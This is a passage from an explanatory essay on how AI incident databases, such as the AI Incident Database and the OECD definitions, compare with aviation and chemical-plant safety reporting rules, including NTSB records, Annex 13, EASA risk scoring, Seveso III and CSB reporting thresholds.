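# What AI incident databases can learn from aviation and chemical-plant safety reporting

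## What is an incident database, and why did AI builders look to aviation and chemical plants?

An incident database is an organised collection of records about things that went wrong, or nearly went wrong, in one field. Each record describes a single event in a fixed form, so that others can look it up, compare it with similar events and change a design, rule or training course before the same thing happens again. Aviation authorities, nuclear regulators and drug regulators have kept such collections for decades. The best-known collection for artificial intelligence (AI), the AI Incident Database, opened to the public in November 2020, and its founder modelled it on aviation's.

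### What a record holds

On the evening of 15 February 2017, an airliner coming in to land at San Francisco International Airport flew over another that was standing on the same runway. Radar showed the upper aircraft at about 125 feet above sea level, and the airport's elevation is 13 feet. Nobody was injured and neither aircraft was damaged. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents, still went to the scene. Its ten-page *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on event OPS17IA014 came out in March 2021.

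Its core is a timeline. At about 19:44 an approach controller told the pilots of Compass Airlines flight 6081, arriving from Los Angeles, to expect runway 28 left. He then realised that the flight would land during noise-abatement hours, when the airport prefers runway 28 right, and changed the flight's label on the radar display. He did not tell the pilots about the change, or tell the next controller that they hadn't been told. The next controller cleared the flight for 28 right. The pilot repeated the clearance correctly but kept preparing for 28 left. Soon after 19:57 the pilot called the tower and named the left runway, and the tower controller cleared the flight to land there. About two minutes later she sent a Virgin America jet onto that runway to wait for take-off. Her radar display listed the arriving flight for 28 right, and she thought she had cleared it to land there. At 20:00:13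 an automatic system that monitors the airport surface sounded an alarm. Six seconds later she ordered the Compass crew to break off the landing and climb away. The Virgin America crew heard the other aircraft pass and felt the vibration.

Alongside this narrative, the NTSB fills in fields that recur from one record to the next. They cover the weather (broken cloud at 12,000 feet, ten miles' visibility and a 19-knot wind), the make, age and engines of each aircraft, and the phase of flight, here final approach for one aircraft and taxiing into take-off position for the other. The record also gives the "probable cause", in this case the tower controller's use of one runway for both aircraft, and lists coded findings about the controllers' communication, assumptions and use of automation, and about how the pilot followed instructions. An analyst can use these codes to find other approaches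 on which a controller assumed something false, and see whether the San Francisco incident was isolated or one of a series.

### Hazard, near miss, incident, accident

Safety specialists distinguish between hazards, near misses, accidents and incidents. A hazard is a source of potential harm, even if nothing has happened yet, such as a wire in a cockpit windshield heater that could arc (current jumps a gap) and start a fire. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In aviation, an accident is an event that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage. "Incident" is the general word for a reportable event, but aviation also uses it officially for an event less severe than an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out at once is an incident in the narrower sense, but it is an accident if it seriously burns one of them.

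That illustration is slightly simplified from Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, the post that launched the AI Incident Database. A similar event really happened in June 2015, when a heating wire on the right windshield of a Bombardier DHC-8 arced during an approach and a fire broke out in the cockpit. The NTSB classified it as an incident. Its investigators never learned why the wire failed, but they identified a second hazard. Nobody had trained the crew to switch off the windshield heat, which would have cut power to the circuit.

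Suppose a chemical plant keeps chlorine in a tank. The chlorine is a hazard, and so is a corroded valve. If the valve fails and gas escapes, engineers call the event a loss of containment, which means an unplanned release of a hazardous substance from the equipment meant to hold it, whether or not it hurts anyone. If the wind carries the gas over empty ground, the release is also a near miss. If the gas injures workers in the yard, most people would call it an accident. "Incident" covers all of these releases. The term "loss of containment" is useful because it applies as soon as the gas escapes, before anyone knows whom it will reach.

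Some safety terms have different meanings in aviation and AI. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definitions used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. An "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Under these definitions, an AI equivalent of the San Francisco landing would be a hazard, although aviation classifies the landing as an incident. The AI Incident Database's definition is closer to aviation's, since it covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The meaning of "serious incident" also differs. In aviation it means an incident with a high probability of an accident,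 whereas the EU's AI Act reserves it for specified serious harm that has already occurred.

Near misses have been the hardest events to define. An early OECD working definition, reproduced in an annex to *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023), counted an event as a near miss only if circumstance, and not a safety measure, had prevented the harm. The paper's example is a self-driving car that fails to stop at an intersection and happens to harm nobody. The San Francisco landing would not qualify, because the alarm worked as designed and the controller acted on it. Yet an investigator would want a record of that landing, since it shows which safeguard worked and how many had already failed. The OECD's experts eventually classed near misses as hazards, reasoning that nobody could determine objectively how close an event had come to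 causing harm. This makes the definition easier to draft, but it puts a car that has just run through an intersection in the same category as a car in a showroom with a known defect.

### An aviation database for AI

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit founded in 2016 by AI researchers at Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. In 2018 its members were discussing how to classify AI failures, but they had no collection of failures to classify. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning engineer who represented the XPRIZE Foundation in the Partnership, knew of aviation's databases. He told TechTalks that he committed at a Partnership meeting to "building AI's version of the aviation database" (*The AI Incident Database wants to improve the safety of machine learning*, 2021).

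McGregor's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), names aviation in its first sentence as a mature industry that collects its failures and learns from them. He argued that AI systems were doing harm "without a collective memory of their failings", so companies kept making the same mistakes. The November 2020 launch post also credits the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list as a model. That list gives each publicly known software security flaw an identifier that anyone can cite, and it held more than 141,000 entries at the time.

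The case for copying aviation relied on one statistic. According to the launch post, decades of improvements prompted by incidents had cut aviation deaths eightyfold since 1970. The AI Incident Database's definition page, *Defining an "AI Incident"*, puts the decrease at 81-fold per passenger mile and attributes it to better safety systems and training. Neither page tries to separate the effect of record-keeping from the effect of equipment improvements that would have happened anyway, so the figure shows that flying became much safer but not how much of that improvement a database can deliver.

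McGregor had definite readers in mind, and the Partnership on AI post gives each of them a case:

- A product manager planning a recommender system for children can find incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content, and write requirements to prevent a repeat.
- A risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation can find incident 72. A system had rendered a user's "good morning" as "attack them", and the user was under arrest before the error came to light.
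- An engineer working on a self-driving car can learn from incident 36, in which a camera system in China took a woman's picture on the side of a bus for a jaywalker, and can add pictures of people to the safety tests.
- A researcher can try to count. Fourteen incidents then matched a search for "policing", and nobody had a good way of showing whether such events were becoming more common.

*Cataloging AI Gone Wrong* reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,174 articles about 77 incidents around its launch. Unlike the aviation system it was modeled on, the database relied on press reports for each entry, and its editors decided whether a new article described a new incident or one they already had. For the San Francisco incident, the NTSB had radar data, recordings of the tower's radio traffic and the accounts of both crews.

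### How the chemical plant entered

Chemical safety entered the debate later and played a smaller part. In the 2023 stocktaking, Perset and colleagues gathered definitions of incidents and related terms from standards and laws in many fields, to prepare for defining an AI incident. They explained risk as the probability of an event combined with the severity of its consequences, using the example of a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is higher if the plant is in a densely populated area. Their example of a hazard was a hazardous chemical, which can do harm if it escapes or comes into contact with living organisms. They argued that AI hazards can also lie outside the trained model, such as in poor training data or in letting a system draw conclusions that no human reviews.

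There is little more than this on the chemical side. The stocktaking quotes rules on aircraft, nuclear events, medical devices, road vehicles and cybersecurity, but no law on chemical accidents. It lists consumer products, cybersecurity and aviation as areas whose reporting regimes an AI scheme should align with. One of its definitions of risk does come from an engineering report on the automatic shutdown functions that process plants use.

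Aviation, by contrast, comes up often. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), a paper on grouping reports in the AI Incident Database, introduces the subject with the databases of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that researchers study nuclear and aviation reporting together as models for AI, and describes this work as "quite optimistic". *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems once they are in use, treats aviation as the most informative comparison for incident reporting, but also relays a warning that no historical model supplies a complete template. Frequent use is weak evidence that a comparison fits well, and the chemical-plant comparison may deserve more attention, since AI developers also try to contain dangerous things and sometimes fail.

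### Categories, boundaries and institutions

AI builders can borrow an older industry's categories, system boundary and institutions, but some of these are much harder to copy than others.

Categories include the names people use to sort events and the reporting trigger, which is the condition that makes an event reportable. They are easy to copy from another industry but may not fit AI. The AI Incident Database uses the cockpit fire to explain the terms "accident" and "incident", but according to the database, AI has no lines as clear as aviation's because computer scientists and philosophers still dispute what artificial intelligence is. Its editors accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows as cases come in. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues that regulators in security-critical sectors define incidents by explicit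 criteria and include some events that harm nobody, while at least one earlier AI definition is too unclear for a reader to tell whether a given event counts.

A system boundary determines which equipment, people and activities belong to the system whose failures people report. At San Francisco, investigators found no fault in either aircraft, so the NTSB would have had almost nothing to record if it had examined only the aircraft. It also examined the controllers, the labels on their radar displays and the surface alarm, and it found the cause in the tower. For AI, the OECD's broad notion of a hazard already includes the data and working arrangements around the model. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) extends the boundary much further, to include public information, because AI systems retrieve from, learn from and add to the same pool of it. A boundary that wide would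 capture slow damage that no single developer can see, but it would also make it hard to say whose job it is to report.

Institutions are the organisations and rules that get people to report and get others to learn from the reports. The NTSB assigns no blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. It is separate from the FAA, which regulates aviation and runs the control towers. Both the FAA and the controllers' union took part in the San Francisco investigation. *Beyond Training* argues that operators, regulators and investigators must be separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. The paper builds on an argument by Chatzipanagiotis about the EU's AI reporting rules.

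AI has made the least progress in building institutions. Established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) admits that companies and governments have not formed the incident-sharing network he had hoped for. He attributes the companies' silence largely to liability, because a firm that writes a candid account of the harm its product did may have to give that account to the people suing it.

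## How does aviation sort accidents, serious incidents and incidents?

Aviation law classes an event as an accident if it killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged the aircraft. Investigators can usually establish this from medical records and a repair estimate. Any other event is classed as a serious incident or an incident based on someone's judgment of how close it came to being an accident.

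The definitions come from three texts. Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention holds the investigation standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) follows the annex closely. The American definitions are in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), better known as Part 830 of Title 49 of the federal regulations. (eCFR is the government's online edition of those regulations.)

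### Accidents

Legally, an event involving a crewed aircraft can be an aircraft accident only if it happens between the time the first person boards with the intention of flight and the time everyone who boarded for the flight has got off. A ground worker's death is therefore an accident if the aircraft kills the worker while leaving the gate with passengers aboard, but a mechanic's death is not if the aircraft slips off its jacks in a hangar overnight.

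A death counts if it comes within 30 days. Annex 13 draws that line "for statistical uniformity only", according to a note that appears in the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka's *Aircraft accident and incidents*. An injury is serious, in both American and European law, if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it puts the person in hospital for more than 48 hours, starting within seven days of the injury;
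- it breaks a bone, other than a simple fracture of a finger, toe or the nose;
- it causes severe bleeding, or damages nerves, muscles or tendons (in the European text, only through a laceration);
- it affects an internal organ;
- it involves second- or third-degree burns, or burns of any degree over more than 5% of the body.

A doctor can check every item on that list, and none depends on how much danger the flight was in. Turbulence that breaks one passenger's arm counts as an accident, even if the other passengers hardly notice, but a near miss of a few metres between two full airliners does not.

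Damage counts when it harms the aircraft's structural strength, performance or flight characteristics and would normally call for major repair or replacement of the part. Both texts then leave out a good deal of expensive but tolerable damage, such as the failure of a single engine, burst tyres, worn-out brakes, bent wingtips and small dents in the skin. The two sets of rules differ at the edges:

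| Element | United States, Part 830 | European Union, Regulation 996/2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the injury | No separate condition | Being in the aircraft, touching part of it, or jet blast; not natural causes, self-harm, violence by others, or harm to hidden stowaways |
| Extra kind of serious injury | None | Verified exposure to infectious substances or harmful radiation |
| Damage that only one text leaves out | Flaps | Windscreens, antennas and probes; minor damage from hail or birds |
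| Missing aircraft | Operator must give notice if it is overdue and believed to have had an accident | An accident in itself |
| Drones: time window | From activation for flight to deactivation after the mission | From readiness to move until it stops and its main engine shuts down |
| Drones: damage | Counts only if the aircraft holds an airworthiness certificate | Counts as for other aircraft |

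A wrecked flap can make an event an accident in Europe but not in the United States. The damage test also needs more expertise than the injury test. *Accident or Incident?* (Hodges and Crookshanks, 2021) describes the damage test from inside the NTSB, where air safety investigators and aerospace engineers have to decide whether an event is an accident or an incident. They can at least inspect the aircraft, and a second engineer can check their work.

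### Serious incidents

In both American and European law, an incident is any event other than an accident that "affects or could affect" safe operation. This covers many events, and the rules classify the worst of them as serious incidents, though American law and Annex 13 do this differently.

Part 830 requires an operator to notify the nearest NTSB office immediately after an accident or any of twelve numbered kinds of "serious incident". These include a flight-control failure, a crew member too ill to work, an in-flight fire, a mid-air collision, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, and an airliner landing on the wrong runway. Most items need no estimate of probability, because they are events an operator can observe, such as displays going blank. One exception is an alert from the on-board system that warns of other aircraft, which counts only if the flight was on an instrument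 flight plan and the pilot had to obey the alert to avert "a substantial risk of collision".

A list is quick to apply, but it misses any event its drafters left off. For example, if two light aircraft without such a warning system are flying by sight and pass within a few metres of each other, the list does not require either operator to notify the NTSB.

Annex 13 and the European regulation use a general test instead. They define a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". *30 years of investigating serious incidents*, from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), quotes the international standard, under which an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result". The label matters because European authorities must investigate every accident and serious incident, with exceptions for certain classes of aircraft, but can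 choose whether to investigate a lesser incident.

For years the main help with "high probability" was a list of examples attached to the annex. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) reports that some countries had been using the examples as a checklist, which ICAO never intended. In July 2020 ICAO added a short method. The Hong Kong investigation authority, AAIA, sets it out as two questions:

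1. Is there a credible way in which this event could have grown into an accident?
2. If so, were the remaining defences effective, meaning that several would have had to fail together, or limited, meaning that few or none were left or that only luck prevented the accident?

An event is a serious incident if it could credibly have become an accident and the defences against that were limited. Otherwise it is an ordinary incident. Investigators count the defences that worked and any that remained unused, but not those that failed. Defences include crew training, air traffic control, alarms, duplicate systems and the layout of the airport.

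The Australian paper gives several examples. When one engine of a twin-engine jet stops in cruise, the credible outcome is a diversion to another airport, so the event is an incident. When the only engine of a light aircraft stops, the classification depends on where it is flying, because the defences are limited over a city but effective over an airfield. If two aircraft lose their required separation and both crews follow their collision-avoidance alerts, the event is probably an incident. If they pass within 100 feet and controllers notice only at that moment, it is "definitely" a serious incident. The San Francisco landing falls somewhere between these last two cases. The arriving jet passed little more than 100 feet above the runway, but the alarm had already sounded and the controller had ordered the crew to climb.

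This test partly resembles the early OECD definition of an AI near miss, which counted only harm that circumstance had prevented. Aviation also treats an escape by luck as more serious than one due to a safeguard. But it still classifies an event that a safeguard stopped as an ordinary incident, whereas the OECD draft would not have counted it as a near miss.

### Occurrence reports

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers every "occurrence", defined as a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. Occurrences include accidents and serious incidents, but most are far milder.

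Reporting is mandatory for events that may pose a significant risk and fall into one of four groups: the operation of the aircraft, its technical condition and maintenance, air navigation services, and airports and ground handling. The duty applies to companies and to specific kinds of worker, including pilots in command, designers, mechanics, air traffic controllers, airport safety staff and the people who fuel and de-ice aircraft. These workers must report an event within 72 hours of learning of it, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours from learning of the event to pass the details to the national authority or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

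If the employer's analysis finds an actual or potential safety risk, preliminary results are due within 30 days of the worker's report, and final results are due, in principle, within three months. Every employer and every member state must also run a voluntary reporting channel. It covers events outside the mandatory categories, reports from people outside the named jobs, and hazards that have not yet led to any event.

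The label "incident" is too coarse to pick out the reports that matter from so many, so each stored report carries a risk score, which the authority reviews. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* (2020) describes the scoring method.

The analyst first asks what type of accident the event could most likely have become, and how many people it could have killed. The answer is a letter: X for more than 100 possible deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, I for a single death and E for injuries only. Then the analyst estimates how close the accident was, by adding up the barriers that still stood in its way. There are eight, each with a fixed weight:

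| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| Planning before the flight | 2 |
| Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| Situational awareness and action | 2 |
| Warning systems, and people's response to them | 3 |
| Late recovery | 1 |
| Protections, including luck | 1 |
| Low energy (for minor types of accident only) | 1 |

The analyst counts the barrier that stopped the event and any later ones that were still in place. Failed barriers add nothing to the sum. A conversion table turns the sum into a digit from 0, when the accident has happened, to 9, when an accident was remote. The letter and digit together place the event in a red, yellow or green zone. Each pair also has a numerical value, so analysts can add up the risk of many events. Each step closer to the accident multiplies that value by ten.

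The scores can reverse the legal ranking. An analyst would probably score the accident in which turbulence broke a passenger's arm as E0, which is yellow and worth 1,000. If two airliners with more than 100 seats each avoided a mid-air collision only by luck, the event would score X1, which is red and worth 100,000, although nobody was hurt and the law classes it as an incident or a serious incident.

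### The cockpit fire

McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* gives the example of a cockpit fire, which becomes an accident if it burns the crew. The AI Incident Database still has this example on its definition page in 2026.

Whether an in-flight fire is legally an accident or an incident depends on the injuries and damage it causes. If it only reddens the back of the first officer's hand, the event is an incident, because a first-degree burn over less than 5% of the body is not a serious injury. If the skin blisters, the burn is second-degree and the event is an accident. The law sets no minimum size for second-degree burns, so a blister on one fingertip is enough. A fire that burns nobody is also an accident if smoke puts the captain in hospital for three days or if heat weakens the aircraft's structure.

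A passenger's laptop caught fire on an American Airlines flight descending towards Dallas with 133 people aboard, and the crew put it out. The pilot estimated that four or five passengers had suffered burns, according to Ynetnews' *Laptop catches fire on American Airlines flight to Dallas*. A doctor would have to examine the burns to determine whether the event counts as an accident.

McGregor's short definitions match the legal ones less closely than his example does. He describes an accident as a case of substantial damage or loss of life. This omits serious injury, which is what makes the burning of the crew in his example an accident. He describes an incident as a case in which the risk of an accident "substantially increases", which is closer to Annex 13's definition of a serious incident. The legal threshold for an ordinary incident is lower, since it is enough that the event could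 affect safety.

The airline must notify the NTSB at once about the small fire that hurts nobody, because "in-flight fire" is the fourth item on Part 830's list, with no exception for small fires or fires the crew puts out quickly. If the fire had broken out at the gate, that item would not apply, and Part 830 would not require anyone to notify the NTSB unless something else on the list had happened, such as an evacuation down the slides of a large aircraft.

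In Europe the captain would very probably have to file an occurrence report within 72 hours. It is less clear whether the fire was also a serious incident. The examples annexed to the 2010 regulation include fires in passenger and cargo compartments and in engines, even when the crew extinguished them, but not fires in the cockpit. AAIA's later list includes cockpit fires. An investigator who treated the older list as a checklist could have failed to classify a cockpit fire as a serious incident, even though it threatens the pilots directly.

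Two years after the database launched, its own team used US aviation reporting to support a two-tier scheme for AI. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) wrote that people in US aviation have to report every accident, but report incidents voluntarily unless "an interested authority" compels them. They expected AI regulators to develop a similar split.

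This claim is partly right as a description of Part 830. The operator must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but after a listed serious incident only if the NTSB asks for one. Part 830 requires neither notification nor a report for incidents that are not on the list. The claim is wrong about the first notification, which the operator must give for any listed event, whether or not anyone was hurt. Counting Part 830 itself as the compulsion would not rescue the claim, because the same regulation compels the reporting of accidents and the contrast would disappear.

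The cited source is an FAA manual, but another FAA publication, *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*, may explain the mix-up. It first describes a programme through which people can report unsafe events to NASA and then, under the next heading, the operator's duty to notify the NTSB immediately, so a reader could easily confuse the two.

The American aviation rule requires notice of certain events that harmed nobody, and the European rule requires reports of many more. This matters to anyone designing an AI rule, because the simplified version wrongly implies that aviation reports are mandatory only after harm has occurred and otherwise voluntary.

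### Measured harm and judged probability

The injury thresholds and most of the American list depend on observable facts, though these take time to establish. If a passenger enters hospital six days after a rough landing and stays three nights, an incident becomes an accident about a week after it happened. But two investigators with the same hospital record should reach the same answer.

The Annex 13 test and the European risk score both depend on a scenario that did not happen. The cockpit fire shows how widely analysts' ratings can differ as a result, even with fixed weights. Suppose the aircraft has more than 100 seats, the wiring has failed, and the crew smells smoke and uses an extinguisher. One analyst classes this as situational awareness (2 points) and assumes that the warning systems (3), late recovery (1) and protections (1) all remained. The sum is 7, which gives a score of X4,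 rated yellow with a value of 100. Another analyst agrees on every fact about the fire but regards the extinguisher as a late recovery (1) with only the protections (1) remaining. The sum is 2, which gives a score of X1, rated red with a value of 100,000, a thousand times the first analyst's risk value.

The available evidence suggests that experts disagree in practice. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers (2016) asked ten accident investigators to judge the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for 12 real events at a large European airline. Their agreement was low to moderate. In a companion study, the researchers used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots and concluded that only four could serve reliably as experts. These are small samples from one airline, and they predate both the 2020 ICAO method and the European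 score, so they cannot show whether the newer procedures help. Still, experience alone did not produce agreement in these studies, and the ICAO method begins with a judgement of the most credible outcome.

Disagreement over what counts as a serious incident can also leave events unreported or uninvestigated. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau notes that countries in practice decide this for themselves, and relays a suggestion that they investigate too few serious incidents. The suggestion is based on the share of serious incidents among the investigation reports that ICAO holds, which is a weak measure because nobody knows how many serious incidents there were to investigate. The bureau proposes requiring operators to report everything on the list of examples and letting investigators decide afterwards which events came close to an accident.

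European investigators have tried to narrow the differences by comparing cases. They held a workshop on the subject in 2012 and another in Bratislava in April 2023. ICAO's *ECAC ACC Workshop on Harmonising the Treatment of Serious Incident* describes the Bratislava workshop, where national authorities presented their methods and classified case studies in groups. According to Uniting Aviation's *Understanding the process*, the guidance from such work is meant to promote consistency, but each authority still makes its own decision.

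## How do chemical regulators decide which releases must be reported?

Aviation investigators often have to judge how close a flight came to an accident, and they do not always agree. Chemical regulators can avoid some of that disagreement by basing the decision on how much of a substance escaped. The European Union requires a report when a release is large enough, even if it hurts nobody, or when a smaller release does enough harm. The US agency that investigates chemical accidents bases its reporting rule only on harm. The American oil industry's standard uses both tests and also covers warning signs that appear before anything escapes.

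### The European criteria

On 10 July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud of poisonous dioxin. The disaster led the European Community to adopt its first directive on major chemical accidents in 1982, as Magenta recounts in *Seveso, 50 years on* (2026). The current version is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III. It applies to sites where dangerous substances are present above set quantities, and the EU had 11,059 such sites in 2022. The directive excludes military sites and chemicals being transported outside the sites it covers, whether by road, rail, water, air or pipeline.

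The European Union sets two qualifying quantities for each substance. A site that holds the smaller amount is "lower-tier", and one that holds the larger amount is "upper-tier" and has stricter duties. For chlorine, the quantities are 10 and 25 tonnes.

The upper-tier figure also determines what is reportable. Annex VI of the directive, the European Union's *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission* (2012), requires a member state to notify the European Commission of any major accident in which a fire, explosion or accidental discharge involves at least 5% of that quantity. More dangerous substances tend to have lower qualifying quantities, so the triggers vary widely. In these examples they range from 50 grams to 1,250 tonnes:

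| Substance | Upper-tier quantity | Reporting trigger (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dioxins, by toxic equivalent | 1 kg | 50 g |
| Methyl isocyanate | 150 kg | 7.5 kg |
| Phosgene | 750 kg | 37.5 kg |
| Chlorine | 25 t | 1.25 t |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 200 t | 10 t |
| Petrol | 25,000 t | 1,250 t |

A major accident that involves less than this still counts if it has any one of these consequences:

- a death;
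- injuries that put six people inside the site, or one person outside it, in hospital for at least 24 hours;
- damage that makes a home outside the site unusable;
- an evacuation or confinement indoors that lasts more than two hours and comes to at least 500 person-hours (people multiplied by hours);
- a loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone service that lasts more than two hours and comes to at least 1,000 person-hours;
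- permanent or long-term damage to half a hectare of protected habitat, or to ten hectares of more ordinary habitat, including farmland;
- significant or long-term damage to 10 km of river or canal, one hectare of lake or pond, or two hectares of delta, coast or open sea;
- significant damage to one hectare of groundwater;
- property damage of at least €2 million inside the site or €500,000 outside it;
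- effects in another country, if a dangerous substance was directly involved.

The reporting thresholds are lower for harm outside the site. A release must be reported if it puts one neighbour or six workers in hospital, and damage to neighbours' property qualifies at a quarter of the amount set for damage on the site. Most of the criteria depend on facts that an inspector can check, as aviation's injury tests do, although people could disagree about what counts as "significant" damage to groundwater.

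Under the less strict final clause of Annex VI, member states "should" also report accidents and near misses that fall below all these thresholds if they consider them of "particular technical interest" for prevention. An earlier Commission report, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2017)665* (2017), describes near misses as serious incidents that did not become accidents because someone eventually brought the situation under control. The early OECD definition for AI would have excluded such near misses.

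### A chlorine leak that hurts nobody

Suppose the corroded valve on a chlorine tank fails and 1.3 tonnes of gas drift over empty fields, hurting nobody and damaging nothing. The leak must still be reported because it exceeds the trigger of 1.25 tonnes, which is 5% of the upper-tier quantity for chlorine (25 tonnes).

The 1.25-tonne trigger for chlorine does not depend on how much a covered site holds. For a lower-tier site with 12 tonnes, it is more than a tenth of the stock. A site that never holds more than nine tonnes, and has no other dangerous substances to add to the total, falls outside the directive. If it released all nine tonnes, about seven times the trigger, Seveso III would not require anyone to notify the Commission.

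Now suppose that only one tonne escapes, but the wind blows towards a village and the police evacuate 150 people. After three hours the evacuation comes to 150 × 3 = 450 person-hours, which is too few to require notification. If it lasts four hours it comes to 600, and the member state must notify the Commission. The evacuation must also last more than two hours, so moving 400 people out for an hour and a half would not count, even though it also comes to 600 person-hours.

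The 1.3-tonne leak must also count as a "major accident" for Annex VI to apply. The directive uses that term only for events that seriously endanger people's health or the environment, immediately or later, on or off the site. The event need not cause harm, and an authority would struggle to argue that more than a tonne of chlorine in the open air posed no danger. It could argue this more easily for a less poisonous substance, or for a spill that stayed inside a basin built to catch it. The European rule therefore still requires some judgement, but the authority is judging a release that has happened and has a figure for its size.

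### The database behind the rule

National authorities, rather than plant operators, file the reports in the Major Accident Reporting System (eMARS). Article 16 of the directive requires the operator to inform the national authority as soon as practicable after a major accident. The authority then has up to a year from the date of the accident to report to the Commission, whereas a European airline has 72 hours to pass on an occurrence report. Article 18, *Information to be supplied by the Member States following a major accident* (2020), allows the authority to hold back its analysis and recommendations for longer if publishing them could affect a court case.

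The Commission's Joint Research Centre used to run the database. In January 2026 responsibility passed to the European Environment Agency (EEA), which kept the content of the reports unchanged. The agency's manual, *Reporting of major accident information under the Seveso Directive (eMARS)*, goes through the form one part at a time. For the 1.3-tonne chlorine leak, a national official might fill it in like this:

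| Part of the form | Possible entry for the chlorine leak |
|---|---|
| Accident profile | Date, site, reporting authority; reason for reporting: quantity released |
| Accident description | Account of the night; release of gas as the major occurrence |
| Site and installation | Storage; the tank and valve involved |
| Substances | Chlorine, with its registry number; 1.3 t directly involved, 20 t potentially involved |
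| Causes | Plant or equipment (corrosion); organisational (a missed inspection) |
| Consequences | No injuries, no damage |
| Emergency response | Pipe isolated, fire service called |
| Lessons learned | A theme from a set list, and a written account |
| Attachments | Photographs; a separate place for confidential files |

The amount "potentially involved" shows how much worse the leak could have been, so an analyst can look for small leaks from very full tanks without reconstructing what might have happened. The official must also write something under lessons learned, because the software rejects reports with empty mandatory fields. This check can't ensure that the lesson is a good one, but EEA staff review each submission and send back comments.

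eMARS is small. Between 2000 and 2014 it received 490 reports, of which 421 described major accidents that met at least one of the criteria then in force. The most recent figures are in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2022. The database had published 87 events from those four years: 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one event classed as "other". It therefore holds at least 577 events from these nineteen years.

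The latest totals include 62 major accidents in the EU in 2019–2022, or between 15 and 16 a year. The Commission concludes that there were 22 a year, but that is the average for all 87 events, not just the major accidents. Major accidents fell from 24 in 2021 to six in 2022, though much of that drop may be due to delay, since reports typically take between six months and two years to appear and the count leaves out accidents still under investigation. The number of deaths is also uncertain, because the Commission's text gives 40 while its chart of deaths by year adds up to 24.

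The quantity released was the most common reason for reporting in 2019–2022, ahead of interest for lessons learned and damage to property. This suggests that the 5% rule prompts many of the reports. It does not show how many harmless releases were reported because of the rule, since an accident can meet several criteria, and a large release may also have killed someone.

The near-miss clause produced far fewer reports, with 24 in four years from about 11,000 sites, or six a year for the whole EU. The clause covers only near misses of particular technical interest, so this figure doesn't measure how often European plants came close to disaster. Still, the clause lets each government decide which cases are interesting, and it has yielded few for others to learn from.

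### The American rule counts harm

In the United States, the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents. Its reporting rule, the CSB's *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2024), is Part 1604 of Title 40 of the federal regulations. The rule applies to any unanticipated emission into the air of a substance that may cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. The owner or operator must report such a release if it results in one of three things:

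- a death;
- a serious injury, which means one that leads to a formal hospital admission;
- property damage estimated at $1 million or more.

The report to the CSB is due within eight hours. An operator who has already told the National Response Center, the federal spill hotline, can instead send the CSB the hotline's reference number within 30 minutes of making that report. Operators may correct their reports for 30 days without penalty, which makes it safer to report before they know all the facts.

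No minimum quantity applies. The operator must report a release of a few grams of chlorine if a worker breathes it in and is admitted to hospital, but need not report 1.3 tonnes that drift over empty fields. The report form has fields for the amount released and any evacuation order, but neither makes a release reportable. Under the European criteria, the operator would have to report the 1.3-tonne release but not the smaller one, because a single worker in hospital is not enough to meet them.

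The CSB keeps a database of all releases reported since the rule took effect on 23 March 2020 and updates it every quarter. By design, it includes only releases that killed someone, put someone in hospital, or caused costly property damage. An analyst could use it to study what serious releases have in common, but it would be much less useful for estimating how often similar releases end without harm.

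A separate US law bases reporting on the quantity released. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Superfund Reportable Quantities (RQs)* explains that the person in charge of a facility must call the National Response Center immediately if a "reportable quantity" of a hazardous substance escapes within any 24 hours, unless the release has a federal permit. The rule was still in the agency's regulations in 2025 (EPA). The federal government would therefore almost certainly learn of the 1.3-tonne leak through a call to the National Response Center, but the CSB's own rule would still not apply.

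### Four tiers

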